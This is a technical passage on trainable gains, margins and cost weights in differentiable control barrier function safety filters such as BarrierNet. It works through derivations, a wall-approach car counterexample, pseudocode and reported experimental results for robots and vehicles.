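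BarrierNet multiplies a fixed class-K function by a learned gain. One criticism is that the choice of the fixed function remains arbitrary, but the gain can compensate for that choice. If the fixed function is κ(h) = h, a gain of tanh(2h)/h turns it into tanh(2h), and a network that receives h as an input can learn that ratio. The choice matters when the gain network has no information about h, or when the limits on its output are too narrow. The advantage of a monotone network is that an engineer can plot it as one curve and inspect it.

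### Why learned exponents are less stable

A designer could also learn the exponent q in κ(h) = αh^q. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, warn that this may make the system less stable, because the value of a class-K function is more sensitive to a power than to a coefficient. They report no experiment on this point, but the derivatives support them:

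∂κ/∂α = h^q

∂κ/∂q = αh^q ln h

For a car 90 m from the boundary with α = q = 1, raising α by 0.1 increases κ by 10%, while raising q by 0.1 increases it by 57%. At 1 cm from the boundary, the same change in q reduces κ by 37%. The derivative of κ with respect to q contains ln h, which changes sign at h = 1, so a change in q that loosens the filter far from the boundary tightens it close by. The distance at which the sign changes depends on the units of h, and is one metre if h is in metres but one foot if h is in feet.

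The size of the gradient also varies more. At 90 m, the derivative with respect to q is about 400 when q = 1 and about 36,000 when q = 2, so a learning rate that suits q = 1 can be far too large for q = 2. An exponent below one also gives κ an infinite slope at the boundary. A designer who still wants a trainable exponent can write κ(h) = αh₀(h/h₀)^q, with a fixed length h₀, and use a sigmoid to keep q between 1 and 2.

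### Margins and cost weights

The margin m enters the barrier condition as

dh/dt ≥ −κ(h) + m, with m = m₀ + softplus(r)

The designer sets the floor m₀ from measured model error and keeps it constant during training. For the robot whose wheels ran 0.1 m/s too fast, m₀ is 0.1 m/s. The optimiser can then increase the margin but cannot reduce it below m₀.

A loss that scores only speed will push the learned part of the margin towards zero, so that part is useful only if the training runs contain the disturbances it should cover and the loss penalises their consequences. The learned part also needs an upper limit. At the wall, a margin of m forces the robot to back away at m or faster, so if its top reverse speed is 0.2 m/s, any margin above that leaves no allowed action. A sigmoid can replace the softplus to impose the limit.

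The effect of a margin m depends on the gain α. With accurate wheels, the robot stops m/α from the wall, so a margin of 0.1 m/s keeps it 10 cm away when α = 1 but only 2 cm away when α = 5.

A cost matrix stays positive definite if the network outputs a lower-triangular matrix L and the filter uses

G = LLᵀ + εI

where ε is a small positive constant. When the diagonal entries of L are positive, L is the Cholesky factor of LLᵀ, the unique triangular "square root" of a positive-definite matrix. For two actuators, L has diagonal entries a and c and one entry b below the diagonal, and G has entries a² + ε, ab, ab and b² + c² + ε. No choice of a, b and c can make this matrix indefinite. The constant ε keeps the smallest eigenvalue away from zero, which helps the solver.

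If the barrier constraint is hard, multiplying G by a positive number does not change the filter's output, so one of the numbers in L is redundant. Fixing a = 1 removes the redundancy.

The ratio of the weights should have limits too. For the robot that reaches the wall at 45 degrees, if the filter weights changes to the forward speed w times as heavily as changes to the sideways speed, it returns w/(1 + w) m/s both forward and sideways. With w = 0.25 the robot moves along the wall at 0.28 m/s. With w = 4 it moves at 1.13 m/s, faster than the 1 m/s the policy proposed, so it could hit something else harder.

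### The layer in code

For a first-order barrier with a linear class-K function, the whole layer is short:

```
fixed: f, g, h, u_min, u_max, alpha_min, alpha_max, m0, eps

layer(x, z):                      # x = state, z = observation
    k             = policy(x, z)
    r_a, r_m, r_L = filter_net(z)     # unrestricted numbers

    alpha  = alpha_min + (alpha_max - alpha_min) * sigmoid(r_a)
    margin = m0 + softplus(r_m)
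    L      = lower_triangular(r_L), softplus on the diagonal
    G      = L * L' + eps * I

    return the u that minimises  0.5 * (u - k)' * G * (u - k)
           subject to  grad_h(x)' * (f(x) + g(x)*u)
                           >= -alpha * h(x) + margin
                       u_min <= u <= u_max
```

During training, the optimiser updates only the parameters of `policy` and `filter_net`. The loss never reaches the quantities on the first line.

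### One gain, several gains or a gain network

The gain can be a single trained number, one number per constraint, or the output of a network. A single number is the easiest to trust because it is constant after training. An engineer can run the system at that gain from many starting states, plot the permitted speed against distance, and approve it. However, a single gain reduces performance because it has to suit both open space and narrow corridors.

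Using one gain per constraint, as Zhang and Tron do for their remote operators, lets the filter treat a pedestrian differently from a parked car. Deciding which gain belongs to which obstacle is difficult. In the driving study, Xiao and colleagues provide a fixed number of constraints, one for each obstacle the car might meet at once, and assign obstacles to them in order of distance. They move the spare constraints off the road, where these help keep the car in its lane. If each position in that order has its own gain, an obstacle's gain jumps when the obstacle becomes the nearest. A designer can avoid the jump by tying gains to the type of obstacle instead.

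A gain network is the hardest to check because it can adapt to everything in its input. The sigmoid helps a great deal because it keeps the gain between α_min and α_max for every input, including a camera image unlike any in the training data. Tests at α_min and α_max cover the extremes, but not how quickly the gain moves between them.

Letting a network set the gains is riskier with high-order barriers, because every gain except the last affects the certified set. The car that starts half a metre from the wall at 1 m/s is inside that set only if its first gain αₑ is at least 2. If a network computes αₑ from a camera image, it might output 2.1 in sunshine and 1.9 in shade, so the same car at the same speed would have a guarantee only in sunshine. A reasonable compromise is to train the earlier gains as constants and let a network set only the last one.

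Xiao, Allen and Rus (2023), in *Safe Neural Control for Non-Affine Control Systems with Differentiable Control Barrier Functions*, put their extra trainable gain in the last link, as either a single positive number or a function of the observation. Their method covers systems in which the action enters the model nonlinearly, such as a car whose heading depends on the tangent of its steering angle. They treat the rate of change of the steering angle as the action instead, which makes the barrier condition linear in the new action but adds a link to the chain.

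### BarrierNet: which quantities come from which network

Most of these designs derive from BarrierNet, which Xiao and colleagues released in 2021 and published in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in 2023. An earlier method from the same group multiplied class-K functions by time-varying gains, but the designer had to devise a separate differential equation for those gains in every application. BarrierNet computes the gains with a neural network instead.

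For a constraint of relative degree m, the chain of barrier conditions is

ψ₀ = h

ψᵢ = dψᵢ₋₁/dt + pᵢ(z) κᵢ(ψᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, …, m

The κᵢ are ordinary class-K functions that the designer fixes in advance, z is the observation, and the pᵢ are positive gains. The layer returns the action u that minimises

½ uᵀH(z)u + F(z)ᵀu

subject to ψₘ ≥ 0 for every safety constraint and to the actuator limits. H, F and the gains have separate sets of trainable parameters. Each can be the output of a network or a free number that does not depend on z. The state x enters the layer separately, because the filter needs it to evaluate the model and h.

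The nominal action is the unconstrained minimizer of this objective, u = −H⁻¹F, so training H changes both the proposed action and the weights that the filter uses to correct it. Writing the objective as ½(u − k)ᵀG(u − k), as in the code above, separates the proposed action k from the weights G. Xiao and colleagues use that form with equal, fixed weights in all three case studies, so their experiments test learned gains and proposals but not learned weights.

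In the merging traffic study, one fully connected network takes the positions and speeds of a car and the car ahead, and returns both a proposed acceleration and a gain. For the robot that steers around a round obstacle, the network receives the robot's state and destination. The obstacle's position and radius appear only in the barrier function h. If the obstacle grows, the filter changes through h, but the gains remain the same function of state and destination.

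Training is by imitation. A computationally demanding controller, run offline, supplies the correct action for each training state, and the loss measures how far the layer's output is from that action. Dzhumageldyev and colleagues point out that the result therefore depends on the quality of that controller.

The gradient passes through the quadratic program by implicit differentiation. At the solution, the action satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. Differentiating these equations gives a linear system with as many unknowns as there are actions and constraints, and solving it gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every number in the program. For a gain, this derivative has the constraint's multiplier as a factor, which is zero whenever the constraint does not affect the action. A gain is therefore updated only by states in which the filter corrects the policy. In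 the wall example, the derivative of the speed with respect to α is h when the filter acts and zero when it does not. If the training data contain no close approaches, the gain keeps its initial value.

### Driving from camera images

The barrier condition needs the state x, which a camera does not supply, so the network in the driving study of Xiao and colleagues estimates it. Convolutional and recurrent layers process the front camera image, and some of their outputs estimate the car's offset from the lane centre, its heading error, and the obstacle's position relative to the car. Outputs from deeper layers estimate the car's speed and steering angle, which the network differentiates to obtain a proposed acceleration and steering rate. The barrier layer then corrects this proposal. It evaluates h using the estimated positions and applies gains that the network also predicts.

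The training data came from about two hours of real driving, which a simulator expanded to about 400,000 images by re-rendering the recorded scenes. A predictive controller with access to the true state supplied the correct actions. The loss compared the network's outputs at every level, including its position estimates, with the true values.

In the simulator, the network crashed into the obstacle in 53% of trials without the barrier layer and in 28% with it. When the layer received the true positions instead of the estimates, the network crashed in 3% of trials, and the authors attribute these remaining crashes to model mismatch and to the time between control steps. The average minimum clearance was 0.43 m without the layer, 0.55 m with it, and 0.61 m with the layer and true positions.

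The barrier layer prevented about half the crashes, and most of the remaining crashes came from wrong position estimates. The crash rate rose most sharply with errors in the obstacle's sideways position. The safety proof applies to the h that the filter computes from these estimates. If the network places the obstacle on the wrong side of the lane, the filter steers away from empty space, and no value of the gain corrects this.

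End-to-end training can lower the loss on acceleration and steering rate by shifting the estimated position of the obstacle, because the position estimates determine the barrier constraint. A dynamics model can fail in the same way by learning to predict a helpful drift. The separate loss on positions counteracts this but does not rule it out, so it is better to stop the gradient of the acceleration and steering loss at the position estimates and train the estimator on position error alone.

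The gains were not reproducible. Xiao and colleagues show two trained networks whose gains follow different patterns as the car passes an obstacle, and they present this as flexibility. The difference also means that many gain settings fit the training data about equally well, so a second training run can produce a filter that needs its own safety review.

The team then ran the network on a full-size car at a snow-covered test site. Most runs used virtual obstacles, and only a few went past a parked car. In the examples they show, the barrier layer increased clearance, and in one it avoided a car that the proposed steering would have hit. They give no crash rate for the real car.

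### Separating the effect of the gains from the effect of the policy

A policy trained behind a barrier layer improves even if the layer has no trainable parameters, so experiments on learned gains need a comparison in which only the policy is trained. *Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) provides one by fixing both h and the class-K function and training only the network in front of the layer.

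The first test is a cruise controller that follows a slower car, with a cost that penalizes deviation from the desired speed and use of the actuators. A network trained with safety penalties but no filter violated the safe distance and had a cost of 640. Adding the filter after training made it safe but raised the cost to 818. Training through the filter produced a safe controller with a cost of 258, slightly better than a predictive controller at 269. In a second test, with two aircraft on a collision course, training through the filter reduced the cost from 2,558 to 1,901. Both tests averaged only five starting states, but the differences are large. In the first test, training through the filter took 11 seconds per epoch, compared with 0.03 without it.

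Yang and colleagues also tried a layer that rescales the network's output to fit the set of allowed actions, instead of moving forbidden actions to the edge of that set. This layer trained about a quarter faster but had somewhat higher costs. They group Ma and colleagues (2022), whose title mentions generalisation to novel environments, with BarrierNet as work that adapts the barrier's parameters to changing surroundings.

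### Training gains without an online quadratic program

Zhao and colleagues replace the solver with a projection layer that takes its inputs from three networks. One proposes an action, the second outputs the gain, and the third outputs a sideways shift. If the proposal satisfies all the constraints, the layer returns it unchanged. Otherwise, it builds a candidate action for each selected group of constraints by moving the proposal to a point where those constraints hold with equality, then applying the learned shift in the directions that the group leaves free. It discards every candidate that violates another constraint and returns the remaining one closest to the proposal.

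Their main experiment uses a point robot in a square arena with three obstacles. The robot's action is its velocity, limited to 1 in each direction. The cost is based on the squared difference between the controller's commands and those of a simple controller that drives straight to the goal and ignores obstacles.

| Controller | Gain | Cost | Constraint violations | Run time for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
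| Quadratic program | Fixed at 0.1 | 1,095 | 0% | 14.5 s |
| Optimal-decay program | Starts from 0.1 | 574 | 0% | 13.3 s |
| Quadratic program | Fixed at 10 | 379 | 0% | 13.6 s |
| Optimal-decay program | Starts from 10 | 379 | 0% | 14.0 s |
| Network with a safety penalty | Learned | 19 million | 2.67% | 0.4 s |
| Projection layer of Zhao and colleagues | Learned | 226 | 0% | 11.3 s |

The learned controller's cost, averaged over five training runs, was 40% below that of the best fixed gain, but the runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 95. The controller also ran about 17% faster than the quadratic program with the best fixed gain. The table does not include a fixed gain above 10, which would probably have lowered the cost further, because the robot can change its velocity instantly and the cost penalizes deviation from the simple controller. Learning the gain helps most clearly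 when the alternative is a poorly chosen fixed gain. At a fixed gain of 0.1, only the optimal-decay program reached the goal.

Zhao and colleagues report that a controller trained together with the constraints also got stuck less often than a network with a filter added after training. In one case, the jointly trained controller went around a gap between two obstacles where the filtered network got stuck.

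The number of candidates limits how far this approach scales. The original version of the layer checks every group of constraints up to the number of actuators, while the lighter version checks only single constraints and the largest groups. With two actuators these are the same groups, which is why both versions scored 226 in the point-robot test. In a second experiment, on an aircraft with three control inputs, the lighter version was faster, but the original reached a lower average cost in the same number of epochs. With ten actuators and twenty constraints, the original layer would check 616,665 candidates and the lighter one 184,776. At that size, a quadratic program is more practical.

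### Learned decay rates inside a predictive controller

Dzhumageldyev and colleagues put the barrier condition inside model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, applies the first action and plans again. Time advances in steps, so the barrier condition becomes

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(current state)

where the decay rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and plays the role of the gain. At γ = 0.2, for example, h may lose at most a fifth of its value per step.

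Three designs make γ learnable. In the first, the planner chooses γ itself at each step, as in the optimal-decay filter, and training adjusts the preferred value and the penalty for deviating from it. This takes two parameters for every obstacle at every planning step, so their number grows with the planning horizon. The second replaces these parameters with a neural network that receives the predicted state and the values of h, and its final sigmoid keeps every γ within the allowed range. Nothing links the outputs for successive steps, so γ can oscillate along the plan. The third uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. In all three, reinforcement learning also trains part of the planner's objective. When the parameters have an allowed range, a small quadratic program projects each update onto it.

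With one fixed obstacle and a planning horizon of a single step, the first design reduced the cost from 21,712 to 7,156 and the second from 21,892 to 6,627. The first improvement came mostly from the learned weights on the final state of the plan, since the decay rate's two parameters barely changed during training. The preferred decay rate also started at 1,000, although γ cannot exceed 1, so the penalty term pulled γ towards its loosest value throughout. In the second design, the network lowered γ near the obstacle and raised it afterwards. Because the second design also learned new weights for the final state, the 7% difference between the two designs is weak evidence for the richer class-K function.

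The second experiment had two moving obstacles, one fixed obstacle and a horizon of six steps. The controller with the feedforward network collided before training but not afterwards, and its final cost was 15,194. The recurrent network reached a final cost of 14,026 and needed about 170 fewer training episodes, but the authors say this result needs further tests.

All three designs soften the barrier constraint with slack. They penalize the slack linearly with a weight of 64 million or more, so in practice the constraint is violated only where the actuator limits leave no plan that satisfies it.

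### Training through many constraints at once

Implicit differentiation requires solving a linear system at every time step of every simulated run, and the computation grows with the cube of that system's size. Li, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions* that this had limited earlier end-to-end methods to systems with at most about 16 state variables. Their method trains controllers for up to 100 quadcopters at once, with 1,200 state variables and 400 control inputs.

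Li and colleagues solve the quadratic program by repeating an update, T, that takes little compute, until its output stops changing. Each pass uses two simple projections, one that makes the slack variables nonnegative and one that restores the constraint equations. The exact gradient of the result contains the inverse of a large matrix, I − ∂T/∂y, where y is the vector that T updates. They replace this inverse with the identity matrix, an approximation called Jacobian-free backpropagation. In code, the solver runs with gradient tracking off, then makes one final pass with it on. They prove that, under several assumptions about the problem, the approximate gradient still gives a descent direction and training converges to a stationary point.

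With 30 quadcopters, the new method used 235 MB of graphics memory in training, against 2,240 MB for implicit differentiation and 4,028 MB for recording every solver pass. With 100 quadcopters, it used 2 GB, while both alternatives exceeded the 16 GB limit. On a smaller problem with 50 simple agents in three dimensions, implicit differentiation achieved a lower running cost (75.9 against 82.3) and brought the agents closer to their targets. The barrier values stayed above zero in every test run the paper reports.

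The main experiments train only the policy and leave the gains fixed. The method could be extended to gains, which enter the same update T, but its shortcut of replacing the inverse with the identity gives them misleading gradients. In the wall example, the exact derivative of the speed with respect to α is h when the filter acts and zero when it does not, whereas the shortcut gives h/2 in both cases. For a robot 3 m from the wall with α = 1 and a proposed speed of 1 m/s, the shortcut would therefore give a derivative of 1.5, although the gain has no effect on the speed there. The convergence proof does not cover trainable gains. When only a few of the parameters are gains, a designer could compute their gradients exactly and keep the shortcut for the policy.

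## Gains that change while the system moves

A gain network can return a new gain at every control step. For a first-order barrier, the safety proof still holds because the gain multiplies κ(h), which is zero on the boundary. In a high-order barrier, every gain except the last is part of a function that is differentiated again to form the constraint. If one of those gains changes, the constraint must include its rate of change. A filter that omits this rate can satisfy its constraint at every step and still let the system cross the boundary.

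### The missing term

Take again the car that drives at a standing wall with speed v and acceleration a, so that dh/dt = −v and d²h/dt² = −a. With linear class-K functions and gains p₁ and p₂, the chain starts with

ψ₁ = dh/dt + p₁h

and the filter has to enforce dψ₁/dt + p₂ψ₁ ≥ 0. If p₁ changes with time, the product rule gives

dψ₁/dt = d²h/dt² + p₁ dh/dt + (dp₁/dt)h

so the constraint is

d²h/dt² + (p₁ + p₂) dh/dt + (dp₁/dt + p₁p₂)h ≥ 0

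or, for the car,

a ≤ (dp₁/dt + p₁p₂)h − (p₁ + p₂)v

This is the car's earlier limit plus a new term, (dp₁/dt)h, which is zero when the gains are constant. The condition ψ₁ ≥ 0 is a speed limit of p₁h. When p₁ falls, so does the limit, and the car has to brake to stay below it. A gain that falls by 0.5 per second reduces the permitted acceleration by 0.5 m/s² at one metre from the wall and by 5 m/s² at ten metres.

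The chain never differentiates p₂, so p₂ can change at any rate. Longer chains need more derivatives. As Parwana and Panagou (2023), in *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions*, work out, a chain of r conditions needs r − k derivatives of the k-th gain. With r = 3 that means two derivatives of p₁ and one of p₂, and a filter that ignores them drops

(2 dp₁/dt + dp₂/dt) dh/dt + (d²p₁/dt² + p₂ dp₁/dt + p₁ dp₂/dt + p₃ dp₁/dt)h

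### What BarrierNet does with the term

BarrierNet's two navigation examples, the wheeled robot that steers around a round obstacle and a robot that moves in three dimensions, use second-order barriers. Xiao and colleagues include dp₁/dt in the constraint but set it to zero "due to the discretization solving method". That method solves the quadratic program once per control step and holds the action constant until the next step.

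If the gain is also constant during a step, its derivative is zero within the step, but the gain jumps between steps. Each jump changes ψ₁ by the size of the jump times h, and the jumps add up to the change that the derivative would have described. Shorter steps make the jumps smaller but more numerous, so their total stays about the same. The program also treats the state as fixed during a step, and nobody sets dh/dt to zero for that reason, so holding the gain fixed doesn't justify dropping its derivative either.

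BarrierNet's safety theorem assumes only that the gains are Lipschitz continuous in the observation. Its proof applies the older theorem of Xiao and Belta to each link of the chain. For a second-order chain, that theorem requires the first class-K function to be differentiable and its derivative to appear in the constraint. A Lipschitz gain may not be differentiable, and it can still change very fast. For the driving study, Xiao and colleagues require continuously differentiable gains, which ensures that dp₁/dt exists, but the guarantee still depends on the filter including this derivative in its constraint.

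No robot using BarrierNet hit an obstacle in the navigation simulations shown in the paper. In the paper's merging-traffic example, the learned gain fell when the constraint became active. That barrier is first-order, so the proof still holds. With a second-order barrier, the danger arises when p₁ falls as the obstacle gets close.

### A car that obeys its filter and hits the wall

Suppose the car is 1 m from the wall and closing at 0.8 m/s, with p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0.6. Then ψ₁ = −0.8 + 1 = 0.2, so the state is in the certified set, and with p₁ held at 1 the car would never reach the wall. Now let the network lower p₁ to 0.5 almost instantly, while the filter ignores the derivative. ψ₁ drops to −0.8 + 0.5 = −0.3. From then on the filter enforces

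a ≤ 0.3h − 1.1v

If the policy keeps pushing towards the wall, the car follows this limit exactly, and its distance solves

d²h/dt² + 1.1 dh/dt + 0.3h = 0

With h = 1 and dh/dt = −0.8 at the start, the solution is

h(t) = 3e^(−0.6t) − 2e^(−0.5t)

The distance reaches zero when e^(0.1t) = 1.5, after 10 ln 1.5 ≈ 4.05 seconds. It keeps falling to about −0.018 m at 5.9 seconds, even though the filter's constraint holds throughout the run. The filter then slowly brings the car back towards the surface.

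A car that touches a wall at 2.6 cm/s does little damage, but the example uses mild numbers. If p₁ drops from 2 to 0.5 while the car is one metre away and closing at 1.5 m/s, the car hits the wall after 1.05 seconds at 0.53 m/s. A slow drop is much less harmful. If p₁ takes ten seconds to fall from 1 to 0.5 in the original example, the car still crosses the boundary after about 15 seconds, but at less than 0.01 mm/s. A collision count from simulations would probably miss that crossing.

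In general, if the gains stay constant after the drop and the policy keeps pushing, the car reaches the wall exactly when

v > max(p₁, p₂) · h

with the new gains and with v and h measured at the drop. In the example, 0.8 is greater than 0.6. Had p₂ been 0.9, the same drop in p₁ would not have caused a collision.

The larger gain matters because constant linear gains enter the constraint only through their sum and their product. Swapping p₁ and p₂ leaves the filter unchanged, so the proof works in either order, and a starting state is safe if either order covers it. The swap also shows what a filter without the derivative term does guarantee. If p₂ is constant, its constraint is the same as

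dφ/dt + p₁φ ≥ 0, with φ = dh/dt + p₂h

This is a correct chain in which the constant p₂ comes first and the changing p₁ comes last. Leaving out dp₁/dt is therefore safe for every start with v ≤ p₂h, however p₁ changes. Starts that satisfy v ≤ p₁h but not v ≤ p₂h lose their guarantee, as in the example of 0.8 m/s at one metre. This argument works only for linear class-K functions and a constant p₂, so it doesn't apply to BarrierNet's navigation examples, where the network changes both gains.

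### Gains that depend on the speed

If p₁ is a function of the state, its derivative is ∇p₁ᵀ(f + gu), which can contain the action. Suppose a network has learned p₁ = 0.5 + 0.5v, so that a faster car gets a higher gain. For the car at the wall,

dψ₁/dt = (0.5h − 1)a − p₁v

Closer than 2 m, the constraint limits the acceleration from above, as usual. Beyond 2 m, the factor in front of a is positive, and the constraint sets a *minimum* acceleration instead, because speeding up raises the speed limit faster than it raises the speed. At exactly 2 m, the acceleration has no effect on the constraint and ψ₁ = 1 at every speed. With p₂ = 1, the constraint then reduces to p₁v ≤ 1, which no action satisfies above 1 m/s, although the state is well inside the certified set. At 2 m/s, raising p₂ to 3 or more gives the car a permitted action again.

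The gain network for BarrierNet's wheeled robot takes the robot's heading and speed as inputs. The robot's two actions change these inputs, so the gain's time derivative, which the filter omits, also depends on the action.

In a chain of three or more conditions, the action can appear too early. The derivative of p₁ is then already part of ψ₂, which comes before the final constraint. If that derivative contains the action, ψ₂ no longer depends on the state alone, and differentiating it again brings in the rate of change of the action. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet*, exclude this in the version of January 2026. They train controllers for tasks with time limits, such as reaching a region before a deadline, and a network updates the gains as the state changes. For a barrier of relative degree m they require

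L_g L_f^k pᵢ = 0, with k = m − 2 − i, for i = 1, …, m − 2

Here L_f p = ∇pᵀf is the rate at which p changes when the action is zero, L_f^k applies this operation k times, and L_g p = ∇pᵀg is the effect of the action on the rate of change of p. For m = 3 the condition is L_g p₁ = 0, so the action must not directly affect the rate of change of p₁. For example, if a car's action is the rate of change of its acceleration, p₁ may depend on position and speed but not on acceleration.

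For m = 4, the formula gives L_g L_f p₁ = 0 and L_g p₂ = 0. It should also include L_g p₁ = 0, because the first derivative of p₁ already appears in ψ₂. The theorem's wording covers this condition, since it requires every derivative up to ψ₍ₘ₋₁₎ to be independent of the action, but a designer who checks only the formula could miss it.

The condition imposes no restriction when m = 2. The action may enter through dp₁/dt because this derivative appears only in the last constraint, which stays linear in the action. Linearity is enough for a quadratic program, but it doesn't ensure that a permitted action exists, as the car at 2 m shows. Liu and colleagues handle feasibility separately by including it in the training objective.

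### Holding the gain still, or letting it only rise

The simplest remedy is to keep p₁ constant for a whole run. Its derivative is then zero, so the older theorem applies as written. The gain can still differ between runs. In the earlier conference version of their method, Liu and colleagues computed each gain from the starting state and held it until the run ended. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) likewise defines rate-tunable barrier functions so that the initial gain can depend on the initial state. Liu and colleagues later gave up constant gains because they cannot adapt during a run.

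The gain can also jump occasionally if the controller first checks that ψ₁ is nonnegative with the new gain. The gain is constant between jumps, so the proof can restart after each one. For the car, the check is v ≤ p₁h. In the counterexample, p₁ could have dropped to 0.8 but not to 0.5. This check ignores actuator limits. Kim and colleagues use a stronger one, which validates a candidate set of gains over a finite prediction horizon before the filter adopts it, and they show that repeated validation over overlapping intervals preserves safety. Their network evaluates candidates but does not choose the gain directly, because an overconfident prediction would then immediately change which actions the filter permits.

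A gain that can only rise needs no check, because when dp₁/dt ≥ 0 and h ≥ 0, the missing term is nonnegative and the constraint without it is stricter than the correct one. An architecture can enforce this by never letting the gain fall below its highest value so far. But a single tight manoeuvre then leaves the filter aggressive for the rest of the run. A car that cruises at 10 m/s with both gains at 1 starts to brake 20 m from the wall and never brakes harder than 3.7 m/s². Once p₁ has risen to 5, it starts to brake at 12 m and peaks at 6.7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road and too much on a wet one.

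### Limiting the rate, or putting it in the constraint

A designer who wants the gain to fall as well can limit how fast it falls. If p₁ never drops by more than r per second, replacing dp₁/dt by −r covers the worst case:

a ≤ (p₁p₂ − r)h − (p₁ + p₂)v

The filter then needs no derivative, which is convenient when the gain comes from a camera image. The limit r must stay below the smallest value of p₁p₂, or a car standing still in front of the wall would have to reverse. If p₁ can go down to 0.5 and p₂ is 0.6, r has to be below 0.3. With r = 0.1, the drop from 1 to 0.5 takes at least five seconds. The car also brakes earlier even when the gain is constant. At 10 m/s with p₁ = 1, it starts to brake 32 m from the wall instead of 27 m.

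Without the term −rh in the constraint, a rate limit reduces the error but does not eliminate it. If ψ₁ = 0 and the policy is pushing towards the wall, any decrease in p₁ makes ψ₁ negative.

Keeping the gain's actual derivative in the constraint removes this standing loss. When the gain is a function of the state, automatic differentiation gives its gradient ∇p₁, and the system model gives the state's rate of change. Training must then differentiate ∇p₁ with respect to the network's parameters. The network also needs smooth activation functions, because the gradient of a network with ReLU units (which output the larger of zero and their input) jumps as the state changes, and the filter's action would jump with it. The method doesn't work with camera images, because the model doesn't predict how the next image will differ. Comparing the last two gains gives the past rate of change, which may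 differ from the next.

The correct constraint can also require more braking than the machine can produce. In the counterexample, if p₁ falls from 1 to 0.5 over one second, the car must brake at 1.2 m/s² at the start of the fall, compared with 0.7 m/s² without the derivative term. If the fall takes a tenth of a second, the car must brake at 5.7 m/s². An instant drop would require infinite braking, which the filter without the derivative term does not account for.

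### Gains with their own dynamics

The adaptive barrier functions of Xiao, Belta and Cassandras (2020), in *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems*, avoid the problem by treating the gain as part of the state. The gain follows an equation of its own, called auxiliary dynamics, which in the simplest case is dp₁/dt = ν₁. The filter chooses ν₁ together with the action:

a ≤ (ν₁ + p₁p₂)h − (p₁ + p₂)v

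subject to ν₁ ≥ −p₁, which keeps p₁ from becoming negative. The derivative is now a number that the filter has just picked, so it is always available. Their theorem gives invariance of the safe set for any Lipschitz choice of the action and ν₁ that satisfies the constraints, from any start in the certified set for the initial gain.

Since ν₁ has no upper bound, the filter can raise p₁ when the brakes are too weak for the current value. Xiao and colleagues tested this on the 1,650 kg car that follows a slower one, reducing the available braking from 0.37 g to 0.2 g after the safety constraint became active, as if the tyres were slipping. The quadratic program with fixed gains became infeasible. The adaptive one stayed feasible, though its control force overshot somewhat close to the required gap.

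The adaptive filter can't prevent a crash when the brakes are too weak, though. A car one metre from a wall at 10 m/s, with maximum braking of 4 m/s², will crash. The adaptive program still has a solution at every instant before the crash, because p₁ can grow without bound as h shrinks. The theorem doesn't cover this case, since no finite gain keeps ψ₁ nonnegative until contact. Capping p₁ makes the program infeasible, which the controller can detect.

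The program also has more unknowns. With q actions and relative degree m, it has q + 2m − 1 instead of q, and Xiao and colleagues estimate that the computation grows with the cube of that number. For one action and m = 2, this means four unknowns instead of one, though each step still took less than 0.01 seconds in their simulations. The design work may be the larger burden. To stop p₁ from staying high after an emergency, they add a constraint that pulls it back towards a small preferred value, and a designer has to choose that value, the speed of the pull and several weights. BarrierNet dropped the auxiliary dynamics, which removed the equation for dp₁/dt.

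Parwana and Panagou also treat the gains as extra states, but let the designer supply any update rule, even a heuristic one. Their method projects the proposed update onto the set of updates that keep several barrier constraints compatible, whereas the adaptive barrier functions handle one barrier at a time.

The same idea gives a simple way to train p₁. The network outputs a target, and a stored gain moves towards it at a known rate:

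```
stored between steps: p1

target = p_min + (p_max - p_min) * sigmoid(gain_net(z))
rate   = clip((target - p1) / tau, -r_down, r_up)
rate   = max(rate, ((p1 + p2)*v - a_brake) / h - p1*p2)

return the a closest to the policy's proposal
       subject to  a <= (rate + p1*p2)*h - (p1 + p2)*v
p1     = p1 + rate * dt
```

Because the rate is known before the filter runs, z can be a camera image. The third assignment slows the fall of p₁, or raises p₁, whenever the constraint would otherwise need more than the available braking a_brake. In the counterexample with 2 m/s² of braking, p₁ could at first fall by no more than 1.32 per second. The third assignment can also push p₁ above p_max in an emergency, so a designer should record when it does. Training takes more memory and time, since each target also affects later gains and the loss has to be backpropagated through every step of a run.

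*TTCBF* (2026), short for truncated Taylor control barrier function, replaces the chain with a single class-K function, whatever the relative degree. The controller optimises one gain between 0 and 1 online, which is much easier than adapting a chain with one class-K function for every derivative. The condition limits the fraction of h that the machine may lose in one time step, so a nonnegative h stays nonnegative even if the gain jumps between steps. This guarantee depends on how accurately the truncated series predicts h over that step.

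## Where the task loss pushes the filter during joint training

A task loss that scores each action separately and rewards speed or closeness to the policy's proposed action usually makes a jointly trained filter less cautious. Gradient descent then raises the gain and shrinks the margin. The loss makes the filter more cautious when the training signal favors caution, for example by rewarding imitation of a careful driver or penalizing running out of permitted actions. The filter's closed form shows which effect a given loss will have.

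### Gradients with respect to gain and margin

With a linear class-K function and a margin m, the room to spare that the proposed action k leaves is

η = ∇hᵀ(f + g k) + αh − m

Define the direction of the filter's correction as

d = G⁻¹gᵀ∇h / (∇hᵀg G⁻¹gᵀ∇h)

Adding d to the action raises dh/dt by exactly 1. When η is negative, the filter returns u = k − ηd, and differentiating gives

∂u/∂α = −h d

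∂u/∂m = d

For any loss ℓ(u), let s = ∇ℓ(u)ᵀd. This number is the rate at which the loss rises as the action moves away from the boundary. Then

∂ℓ/∂α = −h s

∂ℓ/∂m = s

If s is positive, a more cautious filter increases the task loss, so gradient descent raises the gain and lowers the margin. If s is negative, descent does the reverse. When η is positive, the filter is inactive, so u equals k and both derivatives are zero.

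If the loss is the filter's own objective, ½(u − k)ᵀG(u − k) with the proposal k as the target, then s = −η/(∇hᵀg G⁻¹gᵀ∇h), which is positive in every state where the filter acts. Every correction therefore pushes training toward a looser filter, including the corrections that prevent a collision.

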